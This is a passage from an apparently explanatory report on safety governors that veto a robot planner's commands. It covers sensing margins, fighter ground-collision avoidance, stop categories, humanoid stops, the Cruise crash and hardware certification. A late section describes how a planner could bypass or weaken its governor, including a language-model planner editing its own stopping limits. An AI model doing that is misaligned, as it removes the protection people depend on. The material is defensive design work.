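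Delay also increases the clearance the robot needs. If the time between sensing and braking were 0.75 seconds instead of 0.25, the same robot would need 1.55 metres.

The 0.8 metres also applies only if anybody at the end of the rack is standing still. If someone could walk out from behind it towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the highest safe speed would be 0.15 metres per second. Few warehouses would accept a robot that moved that slowly past every rack. The robot could go somewhat faster by taking corners wide or using a sensor mounted on the rack, because both shrink the area it cannot see.

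The aisle example comes from Or, the founder and chief executive of a company called STATE16. It is an illustration with chosen figures, not a test of a real robot. The arithmetic doesn't depend on Or's role at the company, but the example also assumes a figure for how much clearance to treat as reliable, which is much harder to settle.

### Safety-rated scanners and learned person detection

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam. Like a light curtain, it responds to any sufficiently large object in the protected field. It does not have to recognise people, which makes it easier to verify. The manufacturer can state the smallest object the scanner reliably detects and its longest response time. A safety-rated device also tests itself and signals a stop if it finds a fault. ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of the whole safety function by performance level.

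A typical scanner measures only one flat slice of the room and responds to a cart as it would to a person. A neural network processing camera images can distinguish a person from a cart and a hand from a head, but it can fail without any sign of a fault. If it misses someone in the aisle, the governor gets the same message as it would if the aisle were empty.

Bricher and Müller compared four learned methods using a colour and depth camera and a KUKA arm. To measure delay, they had the robot controller flash a light bulb in front of the camera and timed how long the arm took to slow down. They repeated this for five minutes with each method. To measure position errors, they attached markers to one person and compared the networks' output with motion-capture measurements while the person stood, sat and moved. They then timed the arm as it tightened three screws on an engine block beside a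 worker, ten times per method.

| Method | What it finds | Longest delay | Person walks | Allowance for depth error | Time for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body recognition | A box around the person | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Body segmentation | The person's outline | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| Pose estimation | The positions of joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
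| Body-part segmentation | The outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | Any object in its field | – | – | – | 27.0 s |

Without any person detection, the arm had to move slowly throughout and took 35.1 seconds. The best learned methods were about 16% faster than the scanner.

Body-part segmentation measured depth most accurately but was also the slowest. Its delay and depth allowances add up to 1.45 metres, compared with 0.69 metres for pose estimation, yet the arm finished the task just as quickly with either method. Pose estimation was less reliable when part of the worker's body was hidden, which slowed the arm. An accurate but slow detector can therefore match the task time of a fast one that gives false alarms about people being too close.

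Errors also grew with distance. Within 4 metres of the camera, both methods that locate body parts had depth errors of up to about 15 centimetres. At 6 metres, the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. The two whole-body methods had even larger sideways errors, reaching 0.77 metres for body recognition, partly because the test compared the nearest point on the body with a marker elsewhere on it. More worryingly, body recognition did not find the person at all in certain poses.

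The timings support using learned detection to save time, but not yet to protect people. Bricher and Müller call their system "not a certified or deployable safety system", and they tested it with only one person and one task. Flashing a bulb for five minutes also cannot establish the longest possible delay.

The arm finished faster with the network than with the scanner because the network let it keep moving quickly where the scanner would have slowed it. If the network misses someone there, that person loses the protection the scanner would have given. A learned detector that could only slow the robot further wouldn't add this risk, but it also wouldn't have saved the four seconds.

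### Putting a bound on perception error

Bricher and Müller based their error allowances on the average error plus one standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in six will be larger than that sum. The sum is a fair summary of a sensor's accuracy but a weak basis for a safety margin, which has to cover the rare large errors.

A method called conformal prediction sets the margin from the errors themselves, without assuming a distribution:

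1. Collect n measurements that played no part in training the detector, and record the error of each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate δ, and take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin.

A new sensing error exceeds the margin with a probability of at most δ, the chosen failure rate, provided it comes from the same conditions as the recorded errors. With 999 measurements and a failure rate of 1%, the margin is the 990th smallest error. A failure rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 measurements. A governor that checks ten times a second makes a million checks in about 28 hours, so even this rate allows an average of one error beyond the margin in that time.

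The bound is also an average, so it can hold over a whole shift and still fail most of the time for people who are crouching, if few people crouch. Failures also come in runs, because a pallet that hides someone in one image will probably hide them in the next ten, and a run is long enough for a robot to reach somebody. The recordings must resemble the workplace, and those that Thumm and colleagues used to test their pose predictions came from only one person.

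### When the planner and the governor share a map

Or describes how the aisle example could fail. An out-of-date map shows free space where there is none, and the planner proposes a shortcut through it. Neither the instruction filter nor the low-level controller stops the command. If the governor relies on the same map, it will calculate that the robot has ample room to stop and will pass the command too.

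Or defines a silent failure as one in which a governor authorises an action that is unsafe in the true state, or authorises an action without enough evidence, even if nobody happens to be in the way. The failure is silent because the robot keeps running normally and nothing reports an error. It makes sense to count the harmless cases, because they come from the same fault as the harmful ones and are far more common.

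A governor that uses the planner's perception misses the same people the planner misses. Suppose that perception misses a person once in every 1,000 encounters. The planner and governor then fail together at the same rate. If the governor had its own sensor with the same miss rate and unrelated failures, both would fail together once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of the misses had a cause that affects both sensors, such as a pallet blocking both views, the joint rate would be about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than with unrelated failures.

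Two cameras mounted side by side would do little to reduce that tenth. A scanner near the floor and a camera on the ceiling are less likely to make the same errors, because they work on different physical principles and look from different places. They also allow a cross-check. If the scanner detects an object where the map shows empty floor, the governor can stop relying on that part of the map.

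### False alarms and missed hazards

A false alarm occurs when the governor intervenes although no constraint was about to be broken. A missed hazard occurs when a constraint was about to be broken and the governor fails to intervene. With a given sensor, reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose a robot must slow down whenever a person is closer than some limit, and its distance readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The governor adds a margin to the limit. The table gives the chances of a false alarm and a missed hazard for a single reading.

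| Added margin | Misses a person exactly at the limit | Slows for a person 25 cm beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 10 cm | 16% | 7% |
| 20 cm | 2.3% | 31% |
| 30 cm | 0.1% | 69% |

A more accurate sensor reduces both misses and unnecessary slowdowns. With errors half as large, a 15-centimetre margin would give a miss rate of 0.1% and an unnecessary slowdown rate of 2.3%. Waiting for two detections in a row before reacting filters out brief glitches but adds delay. At ten pictures a second, a walking person comes 16 centimetres closer while the robot waits for one extra picture.

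Real hazards are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If 1,000 people pass a robot in a day and only one is in danger, a governor that reacts wrongly to 1% of the others will make about ten false stops for each justified one. People then look for ways to switch the governor off, which also removes its protection against real hazards.

The acceptable balance between missed hazards and false alarms depends on how disruptive an unnecessary intervention is. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lifts with fighter aircraft. A lift door must almost never close on somebody, and if it reopens too often, people can usually take the stairs. An unnecessary recovery in a fighter interrupts the mission, so designers allow very few.

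Hobbs and colleagues list four ways to measure how much a governor interferes:

- **Activations.** This is the number of seconds or control steps in which the governor is in charge. The result depends heavily on the planner and the task. Liu and colleagues' humanoid governor intervened about three times as often from one standing position as from the other, so a fair comparison between governors needs the same planner and the same tasks.
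- **Size of the change.** This is usually the difference between the proposed and the executed action. An average can hide a few violent stops among many small trims.
- **Timing.** An intervention should come close to the last safe moment. If the warehouse robot, which needs 0.95 metres, brakes 2 metres from a shelf while moving at 1.2 metres per second, it has acted about 0.9 seconds early.
- **Size of the safe set.** A larger set gives the planner more room. This measure does not depend on any one planner, but for a robot with many joints it may be impossible to calculate.

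A governor that never intervened would get perfect scores on the first three measures, so those scores are useful only alongside a count of missed hazards. Testers can't get that count from the governor's log, because hazards that its sensors missed aren't recorded there. They need a separate, more accurate record of where everyone was, such as motion capture data.

### Auto GCAS

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has one of the longest public records of any safety governor. It rolls the wings level and pulls up to keep pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers.

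Its designers ranked their requirements in an order that may look odd for a collision avoidance system. Hobbs and colleagues give them in general form:

1. **Do no harm.** The recovery must not make the aircraft uncontrollable. It must not start during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt it.
2. **Do not interfere.** The recovery must not start during a landing. The pilot can turn the system off or choose the level of protection, and the system records data on every activation.
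3. **Prevent collisions.** The recovery starts when its predicted path, with buffers, meets the terrain, and stops as soon as the aircraft will clear it.

Preventing collisions comes last among the requirements because the system is useful only if pilots leave it on. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues write that the order of the requirements was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

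The 1995 pilot study quantified "do not interfere" with a criterion of 1.5 seconds of "time available", which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground and increases the earlier the recovery starts. Pilots dived at various angles, speeds and loads, and after each run they rated the timing and aggressiveness of the recovery and their own anxiety. With less than 1.5 seconds available, an alert pilot would already have acted. For low-level flying, pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers, which interrupts them less often but gives less protection.

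The designers also had to consider the effects of bad data. If the navigation system gave the wrong attitude, a recovery might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software tests therefore look for single faults that could cause such an error. Hobbs and colleagues describe two common software checks. One monitors each component for a regular "heartbeat" signal, and the other rejects values outside a reasonable range. The range check can't detect an altitude that is wrong but plausible.

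Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, reports that flight testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 0.2% per recovery, assuming the tests resembled service.

The rescue of May 2016 shows why Auto GCAS acts instead of only warning. As the unconscious student's aircraft dived, his instructor radioed him three times to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. A cockpit voice also called "altitude" and then "pull up", but the student could not respond. Auto GCAS began its recovery at about the time of the third radio call. According to Lockheed Martin, the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself. The US Navy's F/A-18s have had a system that only warns, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets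 and Growlers* (2025) explains. The Navy now plans to install the automatic version, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

Auto GCAS had saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots by December 2026, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who was announcing a sale of the system to Israel (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The seller has an interest in the number, but the US Air Force Research Laboratory's own older count is close, at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). Neither count covers false alarms or crashes that the system failed to prevent.

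### From fighter aircraft to robots

Much of the engineering carries over from fighters to robots. A robot's governor can use one simple, predictable manoeuvre, check its own inputs and record every intervention. Its designers can set the timing of interventions by experiment. A robot has no pilot to ask, but workers standing beside it could signal when they want it to slow down. They might well want it to brake earlier than safety requires, though, and more false alarms are acceptable in a robot that loses only a few seconds to each one than in a fighter.

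Sensing is much easier for Auto GCAS because it compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of fixed terrain and does not have to detect people stepping out from behind racks. Its record provides good evidence for the trigger and the manoeuvre, but almost none about detecting people.

The two kinds of governor also have to intervene at very different rates. Trained pilots rarely fly into the ground, and Auto GCAS has saved about one F-16 a year. A learned planner may propose something dangerous many times a day. If a governor failed once in every 1,000 times it was needed, a fleet that needed it once a year would probably never have a failure, while a robot that needed it 100 times a day would have one about every ten days.

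Auto GCAS and a robot's governor differ most in how they can safely respond to their own faults. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, which is usually safe because a pilot is still flying the aircraft. If a robot's governor stopped intervening in the same way, the planner would control the motors unchecked. A robot that loses its sensors therefore has to be brought under control by other means, and it may well be unable to see where it is stopping.

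## What the robot does after a veto

A governor that vetoes an action has to replace it with another, because a robot's weight, speed or load can keep it moving without a command. A hovering drone falls if its motors receive no command, and an arm holding up a heavy part lowers it onto whatever is underneath if its motors stop applying force. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state and a backup manoeuvre that gets the robot there. Both may have to work just after a sensor, a radio link or the main computer has failed, since such faults are also reasons to stop.

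### Cutting the power

EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to what happens to the power.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and brakes or friction do the rest | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control | Off once it has stopped |
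| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control | On, so the motors can hold it still |

For a fixed arm or a wheeled vehicle, the accepted safe state is stationary with the power off. In a typical industrial arm, electric current holds the joint brakes open, and springs close them when the current stops. A cart on a level floor rolls to a halt and stays there. Neither machine needs energy, sensors or software to remain safe, so the stop still works if every computer has crashed. A category 1 stop reaches the same state more gently and can keep an arm on its planned path, but it needs the motor controllers to work for a little longer.

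Engineers can also estimate how often the power switch will fail. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by Caiwu Ding and colleagues at Siemens, cites a reference design in which two monitored contactors (heavy-duty relays) cut the power. That part of the system has an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours.

### The humanoid that needs power to be safe

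A walking robot falls over when its power is cut, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Its safe state is standing still in balance, which requires working motors, sensors and balancing software. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch with the standards the "fail-passive gap".

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of Digit, the company's two-legged warehouse robot, that had its safety controller outside the robot. If communication between the two failed, the robot fell. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to a controlled halt before losing power.

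Ding and colleagues built a work cell around a Unitree G1 to find out how much of a humanoid's stop existing methods can certify. The robot walks between two stations along a conveyor and moves a one-inch cube. The workspace measures 3 by 1.5 metres, and the conveyor closes off most of its edge. A light curtain guards the open side. If someone crosses the curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sends a wireless message to the robot, and the robot's own walking software brings it to a balanced standstill. The cell has no contactors to cut the robot's power.

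| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain reacts | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configured setting |
| The safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| The wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms | Measurement |
| Software on the robot receives it | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| The robot reaches a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measurement from video |

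The longest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, and the robot takes about nine-tenths of that to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds. That is more than the shorter side of the cell, so the curtain may have to stand some way outside it.

The robot also stops by itself if the wireless link fails and no valid message arrives within a set time, at most 192 milliseconds. With that limit in place of the normal wireless delay, the worst case rises to about 1.27 seconds. Ding and colleagues broke the connection in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. With only twelve trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. They have not yet reported results for their planned tests of people crossing the curtain while the robot walks or handles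 the cube.

Braking harder may not stop a legged robot sooner, because a sudden halt can topple it. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. Even after it has stopped, a software fault or failed motor could make it fall.

Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the complete system is certified. The curtain and the safety controller are certified components, and established methods can assess them. But the message then goes to an ordinary computer on the robot, which passes it to the manufacturer's balancing software. Nobody has established how often the computer or the software fails dangerously, and no standard yet covers how a humanoid should stop. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the halt to a category 1 stop, although a robot that keeps its power on to stay upright fits the definition of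 category 2 better.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A governor could intervene earlier if it were warned when a humanoid was about to lose the ability to stop. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict this loss for a G1 that takes an object from a conveyor cart and carries it to another area. The prepared stop brings the robot upright, with both feet on the ground and its arms raised beside its body.

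1. Record the robot's states while it does the task.
2. Recreate each sampled state in a simulator and start the stop from there.
3. Label the state safe if the robot reaches the final stance without falling, hitting anything or exceeding a joint limit.
4. Train the network to predict the label from the state.
5. Record more runs, sample most densely where the network makes large errors, and train again.

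When the network runs on the robot, it can trigger the stop as soon as the predicted chance of success falls below a threshold.

In the recordings from the real robot, about 35% of evenly sampled states were unsafe to stop from. Most of these occurred while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The stopping software did not account for the conveyor, so an arm could hit something on its way to the final stance. The robot was rarely at risk of falling at those moments.

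On five new recordings, the network correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe states but raised false alarms for 30.0% of the safe ones. The correct labels came from simulated stops, so the test is weak evidence of how the physical robot would have behaved. In simulation, raising the floor's friction cut the network's accuracy on unsafe states from 88.8% to 74.7%. On a floor with more grip, the feet cannot slip slightly during a sudden stop, so the robot tips over their edges instead.

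Sun and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold would satisfy safety integrity level 2, part of a grading system similar to performance levels. With that threshold, the network caught 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but recognised only 62% of safe ones. Three of the researchers also worked on the Siemens study, which concludes that such a monitor cannot support certification by itself. That conclusion is more convincing, because a safety grade covers dangerous failures of the whole function, including its hardware, and a network's accuracy on simulated examples doesn't measure those.

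Improving how the robot stops might help more than improving the monitor's predictions. If a third of the task is unsafe to interrupt, a perfect monitor would keep the robot from finishing. A stop that first drew the hands back from the conveyor could make many of those states safe to interrupt. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar recovery movement that returns the robot to a state from which the normal stop works.

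### When stopping does the harm

A robot can also stop correctly and still hurt someone. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a home robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. If the robot brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the surface of the drink tilts by about 14 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the liquid rises about a centimetre at the front edge, and more if it sloshes. Braking at 1 metre per second squared keeps the steady rise to about 4 millimetres, but the robot then needs 50 centimetres instead of 20 to stop from a speed of 1 metre per second. The governor has to reserve that extra space before an emergency, so its inputs must include whether the robot is carrying a drink.

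The load remains a hazard after the robot has stopped. If a new task arrives while the robot is holding a cup, Tsai and colleagues want it to secure the cup first. Likewise, a robot that is holding something when an action is vetoed should secure it first. Some grippers need power to hold on, so cutting the power makes them drop whatever they are carrying.

If an arm has trapped somebody's hand against a table, it may keep pressing when its brakes lock. The arm should move away from the table, but only if the governor can identify that direction and nobody is standing there. Rescuers also need a way to release the brakes by hand in case the power is off.

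Where a robot stops also matters. A robot that halts in a doorway during a fire alarm satisfies every separation rule but blocks the way out. A governor could prevent this by treating doorways as places the robot may cross but not stop in. It would then let the robot enter a doorway only if the robot could reach the other side or back out.

### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

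The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), and a front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped early because its software detected that a wheel was slipping. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never identified that a person was trapped, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

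Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains why the car pulled over after the collision. The software could respond to a collision by pulling out of traffic or staying put, depending partly on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. Cruise states that the car would have remained stationary with the corrected software. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes the recall, which covered 950 vehicles, as addressing safety defects in how the cars behaved after a collision.

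The recall report says only that pulling over "could increase risk of injury". Koopman writes more bluntly that the automated choices after the collision made a bad situation worse. He also criticises the industry's term for the state the car was trying to reach, a "minimal risk condition". The term means a stable stop that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash, but nothing guarantees that the risk is the lowest available.

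Pulling over is often sensible, because a car that stays in its lane can cause another crash or delay an ambulance. Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by interfering with emergency responders. But dragging a person is far worse than needlessly blocking a lane. If it is 1,000 times as bad, staying put is the better choice whenever the chance that somebody is under the car exceeds about one in 1,000. The chance was far higher than that after a collision with a pedestrian who had disappeared from the car's tracking.

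### Choosing among several fallbacks

No single response suits all of these cases, so some designs give the robot several.

| Fallback | Where it helps | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A person is near but not in the way | The person suddenly comes closer |
| Move away | The robot is pressing on someone or blocking an exit | It hits something it cannot see |
| Stop and hold | The robot is carrying a load or has to balance | Power or control fails |
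| Sit or kneel | A legged robot is close to people | It loses its balance or its load on the way down |
| Cut the power | A fixed arm or a cart has to stop | The load drops, or a trapped person stays trapped |
| Call a human | The robot cannot tell what has happened | Help comes late or sees too little |

For each option, the governor has to check the load as well as the space around the robot. A robot can combine options, for example by slowing down, placing its load on a table and then calling somebody. If its sensors have failed, moving away is usually the worst choice, and the robot should prefer a stop that the governor checked while the sensors were still working.

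Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, unveiled on September 15, 2026, responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to a company announcement quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). The company's chief technology officer said that the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner. The robot also gives visual and sound signals before it moves, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026).

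Sitting down is a reasonable answer to the fail-passive gap. A seated robot has less far to fall, and if it is stable without balancing, its power can be cut, as a cart's can. But the robot needs working control to sit down, perhaps while holding up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms). So far the evidence comes from Agility's statements and video, which cannot show how often the robot fails to notice someone or falls while sitting down. Earlier Digits worked behind barriers. Agility designed Digit 5 to work without them, and it is due to ship in 2027.

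Testers can look for bad fallbacks by interrupting a robot at random points. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends this test for when a robot loses its permission to act, and recommends comparing the robot's behavior with an exit plan approved in advance. A test that always interrupts between tasks would miss the moments when the robot is holding a cup over someone's lap or has one foot in the air.

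### Who may restart the robot

In the Siemens cell, only a person can restart the robot. After any stop, the safety controller stays latched until an operator clears the light curtain or releases the emergency stop, and then confirms the reset on a control panel. The standards for emergency stops and machine controls prohibit an automatic restart after such a stop.

The operator has to look inside the cell before restarting a robot behind a light curtain. A person blocks the curtain only while walking through it, so the beams can be clear while that person stands beside the robot. A scanner that covers the whole floor can detect that a person has left, so an arm that only slowed down for a passer-by can speed up again without an operator's approval.

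Before restarting, the robot also needs evidence about the state of the task. Ding and colleagues note that a stop during handling may leave the workpiece in an unknown position. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot interrupted while rinsing paint out of a cloth. A record of the cleaning step does not prove that the cloth is clean, so Tsai and colleagues want a restriction to stay in force until the robot has a new observation of the same object, a valid confirmation or a prediction from a trusted physical model. By the same reasoning, a planner should make a new plan after a stop, because the rest of the old one assumes a scene that may have changed.

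After a collision, a robot may misjudge what happened, so a person should decide whether it can move. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that the Cruise taxi should have needed permission from its remote staff before moving again. The staff were connected to its video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. He concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

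Human approval takes a lot of staff time in a large fleet. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld pendant that lets a manager stop a Digit 5 at once. Restarting takes longer because someone has to look first. If each of 500 robots stopped once an hour and each restart took a person two minutes, the fleet would need about 17 people just to restart robots.

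## Keeping the governor independent and certifying it

A veto protects people only if the motors obey it. Four conditions have to hold:

1. Every command to the actuators passes through the governor.
2. The planner cannot change the governor's rules, settings or software.
3. The governor finishes each check on time.
4. If the governor itself fails, the robot still ends up in a safe state.

### Closing the ways round

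Motor drives usually receive their commands over a shared cable called a bus. On many buses, any connected computer can send a command, and the drive cannot identify the sender. If the planner's computer is on that bus, the veto works only if the planner's software never sends commands directly to the drives. The cleanest solution is to use two networks, one linking only the planner and the governor, the other only the governor and the drives. Where rewiring is impractical, the drives can reject any command that lacks a code only the governor can generate.

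Engineers have to trace every route to the motors, including a remote operator's joystick, a technician's laptop and a gripper with its own controller. Alternatively, the governor can leave the commands alone and control a separate signal that keeps the drives enabled. When it withdraws the signal, the motors lose torque whatever the planner sends. This design is hard to bypass and easy to test, but the governor can then only stop the robot, and a humanoid would fall over without torque.

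A governor that runs on its own processor keeps running if the planner crashes or overloads its computer. If the two share a computer, a program called a hypervisor can keep them in separate virtual machines, but they still depend on the same power supply and clock.

The planner must not be able to relax its own limits either. If a language-model planner can write to the file that holds the stopping distances, it can weaken the governor without touching the governor's code. The governor also needs protection from errors in the information the planner is supposed to supply. For example, if the planner wrongly reports an empty gripper, the governor will underestimate the arm's reach and stopping distance, so it should measure the load itself or assume the largest load allowed.

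### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A watchdog is a timer that triggers a response, usually a stop, if a component's regular heartbeat signal is late. The watchdog needs its own clock, because a fault that freezes the governor could otherwise freeze the timer too. The governor should send each heartbeat only after completing a check, because if a separate part of the program sends it, the signal may continue while the check is stuck.

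PROFIsafe, the protocol that carries the stop signal in the Siemens humanoid cell, is designed for unreliable networks. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes how it uses sequence numbers, check values and a time limit to detect missing, corrupted and late messages. The cell's time limit is 192 milliseconds, about five times the longest wireless delay in the study's timing figures. A shorter limit would reduce the separation distance but cause more false stops when the network is slow.

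### A safe command before the deadline

A watchdog reacts after a deadline has passed, which may be too late. The example in de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, is a drone that must stay inside a virtual fence. Their governor checks the drone's position once per period and turns it back if its distance to the fence is no more than

δ_B + δ_P,

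where δ_P is the distance the drone can fly in one period and δ_B is how far it continues before the correction takes hold. Suppose it flies at 2 metres per second, the period is a tenth of a second and δ_B is 0.5 metres. The governor then has to act at 0.7 metres. A drone just beyond that distance at one check has barely enough room left at the next, and if the correction then comes 0.3 seconds late, the drone ends up 0.6 metres outside the fence.

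Software that runs too long can cause this in two ways. It may hold up other tasks on the same processor, and its own command may be late. Operating systems can prevent the delay to other tasks by giving each task a time budget and pausing any task that exceeds it. But the paused task still hasn't produced a command, so de Niza and colleagues add a small piece of verified code, the temporal enforcer:

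1. Reserve enough processor time for the task's normal work, plus a little for the enforcer.
2. If the task finishes within its normal time, use its command.
3. If it doesn't, interrupt it and run the enforcer, which issues a simple safe command, such as hovering, before the deadline.
4. If the task produces its command later, decide whether to discard it, because it is based on old sensor readings.

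The budgets also have to fit on the processor together. Liu and Layland proved that if tasks with shorter periods take priority, every task meets its deadline as long as together they use less than about 69% of the processor's time. For example, a governor that needs 2 milliseconds in every 10, a sensing task that needs 5 in every 20 and a planner that needs 40 in every 200 use 65% in total. The proof assumes that no task exceeds its stated time, which the budgets enforce.

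De Niza and colleagues tested the idea on a small drone. A person with a game controller served as the unpredictable planner, and a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. The governor evaluated its rules in flight with Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, but the researchers could not establish a maximum running time for Z3. When it took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover and kept it inside the fence. Faster versions of the governor needed this less often. The test shows that the enforcer is needed, but it is weaker evidence that the enforcer is reliable, because the paper doesn't report the number of flights or interventions.

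### What a proof covers

A governor is usually much smaller than its planner, so engineers can verify it mathematically. For the drone, the main claim to prove is that every state in the safe set has at least one action that keeps the drone in the set until the next check. A tool such as Z3 can search for a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the claim holds for every state in the model, including states nobody thought to test. Engineers then have to show that the program makes the same decisions as the model and always finishes on time.

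The proof holds whatever the planner proposes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and doesn't have to be repeated when the planner changes. This helps a lot in practice when a robot's learned model is updated often. But the proof assumes that the machine stays the same. If an update lets an arm pick up heavier parts, its stopping distance may change, and the old proof no longer applies.

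Everything outside the model remains an assumption. The drone's proof depends on δ_B, and a tailwind could make the true distance longer. The proof also assumes that the measured position is accurate, no other program can reach the motors, and the processor executes the code correctly. A person chose the fence, and the proof doesn't rule out hitting a tree inside it.

### How often safety hardware fails

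Even verified code can't stop a robot if a switch has welded shut. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such failures. It covers a safety function, such as "stop the robot when somebody presses the button", from the sensor to the part that removes the danger. ISO 13849-1 grades the function using the following quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Category (B, 1, 2, 3 or 4) | How the parts are arranged. In categories 3 and 4, the function survives any single fault |
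| Mean time to dangerous failure | How long one channel works, on average, before it fails in a way that removes protection |
| Diagnostic coverage | The share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect |
| Common-cause failure | A single event, such as overheating, that disables both channels |
| PFH_D | The resulting probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
| Performance level (a to e) | The grade, with e the most reliable |

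Suppose two contactors are wired so that either can cut the power. Each sticks closed once in a million hours on average, and a daily test finds any that has stuck. If their failures are unrelated, both will stick on the same day only about 0.02 times per billion hours. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, they will fail together 100 times per billion hours, over 4,000 times as often. A third contactor in the same cabinet would therefore add little protection. To limit shared failures, ISO 13849-1 requires a redundant design to score at least 65 points on a checklist of measures such as separating cables and using different technologies.

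The performance levels correspond to these ranges:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| c | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| d | 100 to 1,000 |
| e | Fewer than 100 |

### A chain from button to contactor

The Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues cite for its contactors is an emergency stop with three stages. All three stages must work for the stop to work, so their failure rates add up.

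| Stage | Parts | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 0.91 |
| Evaluation | Input module | 1.00 |
| Evaluation | Safety controller and its communication | 2.00 |
| Evaluation | Output module | 2.00 |
| Reaction | Two monitored contactors | 1.45 |
| Total | | 7.36 |

The total is well within performance level e. It corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation, or roughly two every three years across 10,000 machines. Such a failure injures someone only if they need the stop before anyone finds the fault.

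These figures are less precise than they look. Under IEC 62061, a parallel standard, the same contactors have a rate of 7.30 instead of 1.45, and the total rises to 12.4. Both methods still give the chain their highest grade for machinery. The humanoid cell has no equivalent figure because its stop depends on uncertified balancing software.

The calculation covers random hardware failures. A programming error has no comparable rate because it causes the same wrong result every time the conditions recur. Standards address such errors with rules for how engineers specify, write and test the software. Mistakes by a neural network fit neither approach well. If a camera system replaced the button and failed to see someone in danger twice in every million hours, counting those misses as hardware failures would add 2,000 failures per billion hours and reduce the chain from level e to level c, however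 reliable the contactors were.

### What the robot standard requires
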